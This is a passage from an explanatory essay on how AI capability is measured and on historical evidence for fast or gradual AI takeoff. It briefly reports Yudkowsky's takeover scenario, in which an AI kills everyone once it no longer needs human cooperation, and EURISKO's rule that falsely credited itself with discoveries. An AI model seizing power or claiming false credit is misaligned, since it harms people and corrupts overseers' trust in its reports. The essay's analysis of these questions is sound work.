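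Real scores don't fit the formula exactly. Ho and colleagues fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. For the tests with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors showed some specialisation, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that involved images, and Google's Gemini models doing the reverse.

### What the units mean

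The zero and unit of this scale are arbitrary, like those of a utility function. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does multiplying them all by ten and dividing the slopes by ten. In the original fit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. Epoch AI now sets these scores at 130 and 150, so the 15% difference between them doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

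Differences are also less solid than they look. In the example, A, B and C are one unit apart, but suppose that ability is really A = eᶜ and difficulty is B = e^D. The formula becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

and predicts exactly the same scores for every model on every test. Yet the three abilities are now 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is nearly three times as large as the first. If the models came out a year apart, progress was steady on one scale and accelerating on the other, and no test result could show which was right. The same switch turns k = 0 into k = 1 in the growth equation, as it did for Ord's chess programs.

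The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ for this reason. Psychologists chose the IQ scale so that scores would follow a bell curve, and the gap between 100 and 115 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because they defined it that way. Similarly, the sizes of gaps on Epoch's index depend on the assumption that all tests have S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data would give only an order.

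The index also depends on the kinds of choices that caused problems for the formal definitions. Someone has to decide which tests to include, and most available tests cover programming, maths and reasoning. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would stay the same. Epoch warns that a specialised model may get a low score even if it excels in its own field. The index is a useful summary of how well general-purpose language models do on the tests people give them, but it can't compare systems as different as a beaver and Deep Blue.

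### Separate scales for separate demands

A single number isn't enough to predict which tasks a model will fail. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to predict these failures by describing the tasks in more detail. They wrote 18 sets of instructions for judging what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science or an understanding of other minds. The language model GPT-4o uses these instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each demand, according to *Scales++* (2025).

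A question about an unusual chemical might need level 4 knowledge of natural science but only level 1 quantitative reasoning. The researchers build a profile of a model's abilities by recording how often it succeeds as each demand rises. A model that can handle level 4 in science but only level 2 in quantitative reasoning will probably answer the question about the chemical correctly and fail a physics problem that needs level 4 in both. A model with the opposite profile might have the same average score, so the average alone would not distinguish the two.

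These ratings don't depend on which other models took the test, whereas factor analysis can give different factors when the sample of models changes. Zhou and colleagues also used the demand levels to predict success on individual questions, including questions from tests they hadn't used to train their predictor. The method's weak point is that its ratings rely on both the instructions and GPT-4o's judgement being sound.

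Eighteen scales don't add up to one, so the profiles give only the kind of partial ordering that Yudkowsky settled for.

### Human working time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures AI capability in a familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model's own speed doesn't affect its time horizon. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks take people from one second to 16 hours and consist mainly of programming and AI research.

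METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(α × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's horizon. This is the formula behind Epoch's index, with task length in place of difficulty. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes, and halving the length of a task doubles the model's odds of success. It then succeeds on half of the 60-minute tasks, two-thirds of the 30-minute tasks and 80% of the 15-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 15 minutes, which matters to anyone who needs the model to be reliable.

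Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores for AI models closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons. GPT-4's score of 1.60 corresponds to a horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 to about three hours. The fairly straight line in the scores and the exponential curve in the horizons therefore largely show the same progress.

A model with twice the time horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, even though minutes have a true zero and one task can take twice as long as another. METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes. The essay on y-axes points out that if minutes measured ability, the improvement between these two versions would exceed all the progress AI had made before it. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty for them, so steady gains in ability would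 produce exponential growth in horizons. Data on how long people take to answer test questions fit this explanation, but they don't rule out that linear gains on tests bring exponential gains in ability.

### Horizons in different domains

Human working time could serve as a common scale if a model had roughly the same horizon in every field. METR checked this in July 2025 with nine existing benchmarks, often using rough estimates of how long people would take. Horizons for software, maths contests and science questions were mostly between 50 minutes and a few hours, and they doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, but they grew at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

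The hundredfold gap between software and visual computer use is large, but it amounts to a moderate delay of about 27 months if both keep growing with a doubling time of four months.

Epoch AI notes that AI could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read, yet it did worse than people on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about two minutes. People completed 73% of these tasks, while the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%. METR accordingly expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

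METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a day of someone's job. The human times it uses are closer to those of a new employee or outside contractor than to those of someone who knows the work well, and most of its tasks are much tidier than real jobs.

When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the horizon's doubling time was still 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and about 89 days for models since 2024. The most recent horizons are hard to measure. By May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR described any measurement above that as unreliable with its present tasks. A model that passes nearly every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200. METR needs longer tasks to distinguish between such horizons, and must pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

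The figures also depend on the curve METR fits. According to the essay on y-axes, if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon would have fallen by about a quarter. Success on short tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains in individual abilities. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. On some arithmetic tests, for example, scores stayed close to zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

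In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring caused many of these jumps. For example, if a model has the same chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right, and only a perfect answer counts, its score can rise sharply even when its accuracy on each digit improves steadily.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
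|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Steady improvement can look like a breakthrough when a test gives no credit for nearly correct answers. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the models' scores improved gradually. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92% of its apparent emergent abilities occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

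Wei replied that a nearly correct sum is still wrong, and that for many tasks people care only about the right answer. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues gave a different reply in 2024, comparing models by how well they predicted text instead of by their size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until they predicted text well enough, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

The dispute therefore showed that a jump on an all-or-nothing test may come from gradual improvement that a finer measure would have revealed beforehand, but not that all sudden gains are illusions. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, similarly, the bits can fall while the success rate stays near zero. The finer measure is more useful for anticipating the next jump, but a company deciding whether to let a model do its accounts needs to know how often the accounts are right, and that can change abruptly.

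### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. When it later fitted separate lines to two kinds of model, it got 6 points a year for ordinary language models and 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

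The earliest evidence that AI progress had sped up was weak. Ho and colleagues found that it sped up by a factor of 1.95, but when they tested their method on simulated histories with steady progress, they also found a speed-up in 38% of them on average.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, fitting eight kinds of curve to part of the record and checking how well each predicted the following six months. It applied this test to the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, a set of maths tests, and WeirdML, which asks models to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted them best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't clearly show a sharp break. WeirdML showed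 no acceleration, though it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

These three measures may not be independent evidence, because all of them lean towards maths and programming. Models are easier to train in these fields because developers can check answers automatically. Epoch's researchers therefore caution that progress in other skills may not have sped up.

The essay on y-axes also suggests that the tests themselves could have produced the acceleration. If models improve by 1 unit a year at conversation and 3 at programming, an index that weights the two equally rises by 2 units a year. If researchers then publish many new programming tests, and programming grows to three-quarters of the index, the index rises by 2.5 units a year although neither skill is improving faster. Many new reasoning tests did appear in 2024, and they separate strong models from weak ones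 more sharply than the older tests do. METR's tasks similarly change in type as they get harder. Very short software actions make up the easiest quarter, and longer projects take over at about the level models had reached when the trend changed.

The essay acknowledges that this explanation is far from proven. Reasoning models and reasoning tests arrived together, so the index alone can't separate their effects. Testing old and new models on one fixed set of varied tasks would help, if some were hard enough for the new models and others easy enough for the old ones. A separate question is whether AI's own contribution to research helped cause the speed-up.

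### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Scores rose much more steeply in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the test as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which an AI has to explore, work out the rules and goals, and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March, no leading model scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

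Over the same period, Epoch's index stayed close to its trend. The best score rose about 8 points in six months, from 158.6 in early March to 167 for Astra. Epoch's trend line, fitted to earlier models, projected 165.3 for the day of Astra's release, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8.

The two results are compatible. As Epoch AI explains, a small gain on the index can greatly raise the score on a test with a steep curve. Claude Opus 4.6, which held the ARC-AGI-3 record of 0.5%, scored 155 on the index, 12 points below Astra. If ARC-AGI-3 followed Epoch's formula, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% over those 12 points would mean that scores go from 10% to 90% while the index rises about 9 points. At 14 points a year, the index would rise that much in about eight months. Scores on any test this steep will stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if ability grows at a constant rate.

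But the index doesn't fully explain scores on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same index scores, 161.1 and 161.6, and the curve just described would give them about 9% and 11%. They scored 7.8% and 30.2%. So some of the rise must have come from skills or training that matter for these games but only slightly affect the average over other tests.

Scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, lets a model keep notes. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra still scored 96.7% with that second harness when its extended reasoning was turned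 off. TNW, a technology news site, also admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness for both models, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI had noticed the effect before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its score. Strands Agents, which makes such software, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5, the model that officially scored 30.2%. If outside researchers confirmed that claim, it would mean that much of the ability to win these games already existed in July and only needed better software around the model. A graph of official scores would then be misleading about the date of the gain as well as its size.

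Even the official scores can make the same gain look large or small. The score rose from 0.5% to 62.7%, a factor of 125, while the share of available points that models missed fell from 99.5% to 37.3%, a factor of only 2.7. Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how much more capable Astra is.

### Verdicts that survive a change of scale

Changing the scale can stretch or shrink the gaps between models, but it can't change their order. If Astra scores above Opus 4.6 on the index, it still does when the index is squared, turned into odds or expressed as a time horizon. Choosing different tests can change the order, so a ranking is strongest when one model leads on nearly all of them. For example, the conclusion that Astra is more capable than GPT-4 doesn't depend on the choice of units or weights.

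The dates on which models reach a given level also don't depend on the units Epoch chose. GPT-5 reached 150 on the index in August 2025, and GLM-5.1 became the first model from a Chinese company to pass that level eight months later, in April 2026. Such delays bear directly on Hanson's doubt that one project could leave all its rivals behind, because they show how long a lead lasts without requiring an estimate of its size.

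The size of a jump depends on the scale, and so does the claim that progress has sped up. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, it scored about 8 points above the trend for ordinary language models, which were gaining roughly 6 points a year. It was therefore about 1.3 years ahead, well short of a discontinuity worth many years of progress. However, if we stretched the upper part of the index enough, the same model would be ten years ahead. The index can support a claim about a discontinuity only if there is a reason to accept its spacing.

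A jump is harder to dismiss if it appears on several scales that were each chosen before the results were known. The speed-up of 2024 partly meets this standard, since it appeared on Epoch's index and on the logarithm of METR's horizons, although both may be biased towards programming. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet it, because Epoch's index barely moved off its trend, though the change was still sudden for anyone whose work depended on playing unfamiliar games.

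## What past technological speed-ups show

Economic growth has sped up greatly at least twice, once when people took up farming and again when they built factories. Hanson uses those episodes to estimate how fast growth could become after another speed-up. Christiano takes the history of technology as evidence that large changes rarely arrive without smaller ones first. Yudkowsky doubts that either conclusion applies to a machine that can redesign itself.

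### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) divided two million years of economic history into a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. He measured growth by world product, the market value of everything people produce. No records of world product exist for most of history, so he started from estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, who had inferred output from population. Until the last few centuries, most people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people produced roughly twice as much.

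Hanson then looked for a combination of exponential curves that matched his 54 estimates. A fast-growing activity can go unnoticed for a long time if it starts small. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 900 years, while industry produces 1 unit and doubles every 15 years. Industry barely affects the total at first, but it overtakes farming after about 150 years, and the economy then grows nearly as fast as industry.

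Simply adding the curves gave too abrupt a change from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a formula that economists use to combine inputs:

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new activities. The new activity takes over more sharply when a is higher, and very gradually when a is just above 0. When a = 1, the formula is ordinary addition. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

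He called the periods growth modes. In the May 2000 version of the paper, his preferred model had three of them.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

In the formula, industry takes over very slowly, so it comes to dominate late. On this account, the economy was still changing over in 2000, so it doubled only about every 15 years.

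Hanson estimated the next speed-up by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones. He counted the growth of animal brains as an even older mode, because the size of the largest brains had doubled about every 34 million years. That gave him three ratios between the doubling times of successive modes, and applying each to industry gave a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, the economy would grow by a larger factor in the next six years than it had in the previous two million. He was less sure of the date, with estimates ranging from 1976, which had already passed, to 2120.

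Hanson presented all this cautiously. He wrote in the abstract of the December 2000 version that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he complained that a magazine had made him say he expected such a change when he had written in his draft that it might happen.

That 2008 article, quoted on the economics website Econlib (2008), predicts that if the pattern held, growth would speed up 60 to 250 times, and an economy that doubled about every 15 years would double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The week-to-month range fits the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's model, a pace the world economy has never reached.

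### A fast economy or a fast project

Hanson's projection is about as dramatic as Yudkowsky's forecast, but it applies to a whole economy. Many firms and countries would share in the growth, as they did after the first factories. The calculation does not imply that a single project would leave everyone else behind.

Faster economic growth could let one company pull far ahead of its rivals, because it makes any lead more valuable. When output doubles every 15 years, a company that is six months ahead of a similar rival is only 2.3% larger. When output doubles every two weeks, six months is 13 doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times as large. The rival would have to copy each advance within two weeks to stay at least half the leader's size.

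Hanson's confidence that growth would be shared depends on how quickly ideas spread to rivals. Ideas spread fast enough in the past, when the economy took decades or centuries to double. If rivals still needed months to catch up in an economy that doubled every fortnight, Hanson's growth rates would produce an outcome close to the one Yudkowsky predicts.

### How firm the pattern is

The table contains only two speed-ups. Hanson's third ratio compares the size of animals' brains with the output of human societies, and he acknowledged that these are not obviously the same kind of growth. Two or three ratios are too few to estimate how much the next one might differ, even if they are similar.

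The similarity also depends on the formula. Hanson's simpler model, which adds up four exponential curves, fits the record almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%. It splits the rise of industry into a mode that doubled every 58 years and another that doubles every 15. Projecting from that model gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The data are therefore nearly as compatible with a next doubling time of four years as with one of about two weeks.

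Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. World product grew 37-fold over the following century. The simpler model predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Growth since then provides a later test. In his preferred model, the economy should have been doubling about every 12.5 years by 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates of growth, but world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

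Hanson proposed a different check in the Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*. If the change from foraging to farming was as smooth as the change from farming to industry, growth should have picked up gradually from about 100,000 years ago. Many archaeologists had instead described a sudden burst of creativity about 50,000 years ago. Hanson pointed to newer finds that suggested a slower change, including signs of stone-tipped spears some 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. Such finds are evidence against a sudden burst, but they don't measure growth, and they would fit any account of gradual change.

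The ancient figures may be too unreliable to support any particular curve. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced a well-known set of population estimates covering 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a book. DeLong had used these estimates, so Hanson's series includes them. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with two estimates he chose himself: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million about 750,000 years ago. His growth rate for the entire foraging era depends on those two numbers and the population at the start of farming. AI Impacts judged DeLong's series plausible in *Historical economic growth trends*, but did not analyse it in depth.

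Even moderate errors in population estimates can greatly change the estimated growth rate. If the world had 200 million people in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, the population doubled about every 1,280 years. If it had 300 million in AD 1, the doubling time was about 2,560 years. Christiano, who commented on Garfinkel's essay, accepted that an error of this size could easily hide an acceleration or create a false one.

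### One curve or several

Garfinkel was mainly criticising another account of the same history, in which growth has accelerated continuously and the farming and industrial revolutions are bumps on a single curve. The most careful version is Roodman's (2020) *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. He fitted world product since 10,000 BC to an equation in which growth gets faster as the economy gets larger, with random shocks such as epidemics. His estimate amounts to k = 1.55 in the growth equation dy/dt = c·yᵏ, so each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the one before.

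Projected forward, this curve reaches infinite output, and Roodman's median estimate of the date was 2047. He didn't believe output could become infinite, but he took the projection as a warning that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that output might rise enormously or collapse.

Hanson had considered a curve of this kind and found that it fitted badly, with an average error of 10%. Christiano objected that a series of separate exponentials has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman wrote that hardly anyone in this debate had stated what size and pattern of errors would count against a model. He had done so for his own model, and it didn't pass easily. When fitted to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance that the economy would be as large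 in 1820 as it really was. He therefore accepted that growth may speed up in episodes, as Hanson thought.

Garfinkel found clear evidence that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but almost none that this continued a much older trend. His criticism is consistent with Hanson's growth modes but doesn't confirm them. He suspected that pre-industrial growth was too messy to fit either description.

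Newer research questions whether growth within a period is exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, rises by about the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, it takes 50 years to double and another 100 to double again. The yearly amount went up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reached the same conclusion about the yearly amounts even when they began by treating it as unlikely.

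This matters for Yudkowsky's argument, which assumed that unchanging human brains had produced exponential progress. If researchers of constant ability produce only steady additions, k is 0 before AI improves itself. If their ability then rises in proportion to technology, k becomes 1, which gives exponential growth instead of an explosion. The number of researchers also grew over the period, so the true value of k could be even lower. However, economy-wide productivity includes farms, shops and hospitals, and AI research may follow a different rule.

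Yudkowsky objected to the list of cases rather than the curves. In 2008 he said that an invention able to take over the world would have to be as important as animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, but he then called this "the wrong list" because farming set too low a standard. Hanson and Yudkowsky record that when he asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier takeovers of the world, he meant the first self-copying molecules and the human brain, and explicitly left out farming and industry. He thought that putting AI in a series with farming settled the argument in advance, because it assumed that a change in how minds work would resemble a change in what people do with the minds they have.

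The same complaint applies to Yudkowsky's list. Both of his cases ended with one kind of thing displacing all its competitors, so anyone who starts from them will expect AI to do the same. Someone who starts from farming and industry, which spread to many societies, will expect the gains from AI to spread too. The historical record can't show which list is the better guide to AI, because neither includes a machine that improved its own design.

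### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Christiano argued in *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an extremely intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. That AI would also transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power. He therefore expected AI to be changing the economy dramatically before the most powerful systems existed. In his view, gradual progress meant that AI would have a large effect sooner.

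He turned this into a testable forecast, predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. The continuous acceleration Roodman describes would fit this forecast, because doublings that took about 19, 13, 9, 6 and 4 years would all come before one that took a year.

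Yudkowsky answered him in 2021, in the same series of discussions as his exchange with Ngo. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would probably come first, but doubted that it would have nearly as much effect. He argued that a design can contain 95% of the necessary ideas and still achieve almost nothing. For example, Fermi's uranium pile was almost the same an hour before it reached its critical point, but it did nothing remarkable. DeepMind's first AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins, but only its successor was accurate enough to start replacing other methods.

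Yudkowsky also thought world output was a poor place to look for early signs. A company might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulators would take as long as before to approve it. He expected output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI no longer needed human cooperation. He thought the AI would then kill everyone almost at once, so the four-year doubling would never happen.

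Christiano replied that AI's ability to do AI research could be measured too, and that he saw no reason for it to jump from almost nothing to far above human level. He expected AI to take over the research when its contribution roughly matched people's, because if it could already work much faster by then, it would have taken over earlier.

Suppose people raise an AI's score by 10 points a year, and the AI's own work adds a tenth of its current score each year. At a score of 10, the AI contributes 1 point a year. At 100, it contributes 10, as much as people do, so total progress is twice as fast as it would be with people alone. The AI's share keeps growing after that, but progress doesn't jump when the AI overtakes people. Christiano similarly guessed that progress would be about twice as fast once AI did most of the work, and would keep accelerating.

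The model assumes that the AI's contribution rises in proportion to its ability. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that it might stay near zero until the last skill is in place. A research system that can do everything except notice its own mistakes may be worth little without a human supervisor, but a lot once it no longer needs one. Economic statistics couldn't settle the question in 2021 because the ordinary growth seen until then was compatible with both forecasts. Christiano could offer a record of other technologies, and he asked Yudkowsky to name any besides nuclear weapons that had arrived so suddenly.

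### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most systematic attempt to find sudden jumps in past technological progress. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused such a jump, chose a way to measure each one, and gathered historical data.

They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the rise of 200 units is 100 years of progress in five years, so the invention came 95 years early.

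One real case of a sudden jump involves superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance but only below a certain temperature. The record for that temperature had been rising by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen raised it by nearly 58 degrees, which would have taken about 140 years at the old rate.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study by AI Impacts, examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to more than a century. Many of the jumps came from trends too irregular to predict, and the study counted a jump as robust only if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump.

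That share is much too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends with jumps. If their 38 trends were the most promising of 400, and the other 362 had no large jumps, the true share would be 3%. AI Impacts treats its figure as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies, 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. If a third of those held up under closer study, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%, which the essay suggests may still be too high. However, AI Impacts may have missed some jumps because it followed some trends for only a short time.

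The choice of trend can matter as much as the choice of technology. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth had been accelerating towards infinity, as in Roodman's equation. The Eiffel Tower was some 10,000 years early compared with all earlier structures, because the previous records went back to the pyramids, but only 54 years early compared with those still standing at the time.

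Jumps were also much more common in single features of a product than in measures closer to its main purpose. Of the 16 single-feature trends, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, 11 had a jump worth more than a century. None of the six trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a person could clean in a day, had a jump that large. The groups are small, and buildings and ships account for many of the jumps, but the pattern is what we would expect if an engineer can push one feature very far at the expense of others, while overall usefulness requires many things to improve together. The pattern favours Christiano's view, which was about the usefulness of AI.

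The record of AI progress contains few large jumps. The best chess programs never gained more than ten years of progress at once between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that started the recent boom by winning an image-recognition contest in 2012, was not ten years ahead of earlier progress either, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison. Go is the best counterexample. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's programs put computer Go about ten years ahead of its earlier trend, and he agreed that this was a big jump.

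Yudkowsky's argument needs a lasting speed-up, not just a single jump. AI Impacts found several cases where progress was faster after a jump. The superconductor record rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the 1987 discovery, 14 times as fast as before. Aircraft speed records rose by 129 miles an hour each year after a British jet set a new record in 1956, compared with 16 before. But these bursts ended, and no jet aircraft has officially beaten the record set in 1976. The discoveries opened up new possibilities, which engineers then used up, and a faster aeroplane doesn't help anyone design the next one.

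AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that a large jump is unlikely for any given technology, and that the arguments for treating general AI as an exception are unconvincing but not decisively wrong. The investigation supports the general conclusion well. It provides less evidence on whether general AI is an exception, because none of the 38 trends measured something that designed its own successor.

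### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the example both sides find hardest to dismiss. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its weight. Explosives had improved so slowly before then that AI Impacts estimates the jump in energy per unit of weight was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

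AI Impacts found no clear sign that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive energy per dollar than ordinary explosives, though its evidence was weak. The Manhattan Project, which built them, took years and cost tens of billions of dollars in today's money. Christiano thought that a few more years and a similar amount of spending would have brought a significant but not absurdly large improvement in destruction per dollar.

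The size of the military jump also depends on the measure. The American fire-bombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed on the order of 100,000 people, comparable to the toll at Hiroshima, but it took nearly 300 bombers instead of one. The jump was enormous per bomb and per aircraft, but much smaller in the total destruction an air force could cause. Yudkowsky made a similar point against his opponents when he said that one could always find a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like a continuation of past trends.

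Christiano also noted that the bomb was built by a country that already outspent its enemies, not by a small, unknown group. By his rough figures, the United States accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and the bomb project took only a couple of per cent of the total. This fits his view that important technologies attract large investments before they succeed.

The nuclear bomb relies on the same kind of chain reaction that Yudkowsky used as a model for self-improving AI, but an exploding bomb doesn't help physicists design a better one. The case shows that crossing a physical threshold can multiply one quantity by thousands almost at once, but not that a technology can improve its own designers.

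### Tools and rules that improved themselves

Engelbart's project came closer to that kind of loop. His team used its own software to write and organise the next version, so improvements to the tools helped produce more improvements. The software sped up the handling of text, which people could now edit, link and share on a screen. Hanson judged that the tools had not made the team's members radically productive, even at improving tools, though he gives no figures for the team's output.

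Such a loop might stall because the tools speed up only part of the work. Suppose the team spends a fifth of its time on editing and filing, and the rest on thinking and testing. Software that halves the editing and filing time makes the whole team 11% faster. Eliminating that time makes the team 25% faster, after which improving the same tools gives no further speed-up. The loop could continue only if the software also sped up the thinking and testing.

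Engelbart's mouse and linked documents became ordinary parts of computing over the following decades, after many other companies had made computers cheap and software easy to use. The whole world benefited, and his own team gained no lasting advantage. Hanson expects improvements to spread in this way.

Unlike Engelbart's tools, EURISKO was designed to do some of the thinking itself. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it around rules of thumb, such as trying extreme cases, and stored them in the same form as the subjects they were about. The program could therefore apply its rules to one another, test the results, and keep those that seemed useful. By Yudkowsky's definition, this was a primitive form of recursive self-improvement.

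Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Lenat won an American national tournament in 1981 with an odd design human players had not considered, and won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. He had reviewed the program's results throughout and steered it away from useless ideas, and he credited himself with about 60% of the first victory.

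Two tournament wins show that the designs were good, but not whether EURISKO was getting better at improving itself. One famous failure suggests how hard self-improvement was. The program produced a rule that looked for other rules credited with valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rule earned a high rating without contributing anything, and Lenat had to change the program to prevent this kind of false credit.

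EURISKO soon ran out of useful new rules. Lenat concluded that a program needs a lot of ordinary knowledge before it can learn much more, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down by hand. His diagnosis agrees with Hanson's view that ability depends on a mass of detail. Yudkowsky could reply that each improvement to EURISKO led, on average, to fewer than one further improvement, like a reactor below its critical point. Both explanations fit, and one failed program isn't enough evidence to tell where the critical point is, or whether there is one.

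The two projects refute the idea that any process that can improve its own means of improvement will take off. They are weaker evidence about present AI systems, which learn from far more knowledge than Lenat's team could have typed in.

### Electric motors

Electric motors were slow to raise productivity because factories had been built for steam. A nineteenth-century factory usually had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran down from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, and the whole shaft had to turn even if only one machine was in use. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else.

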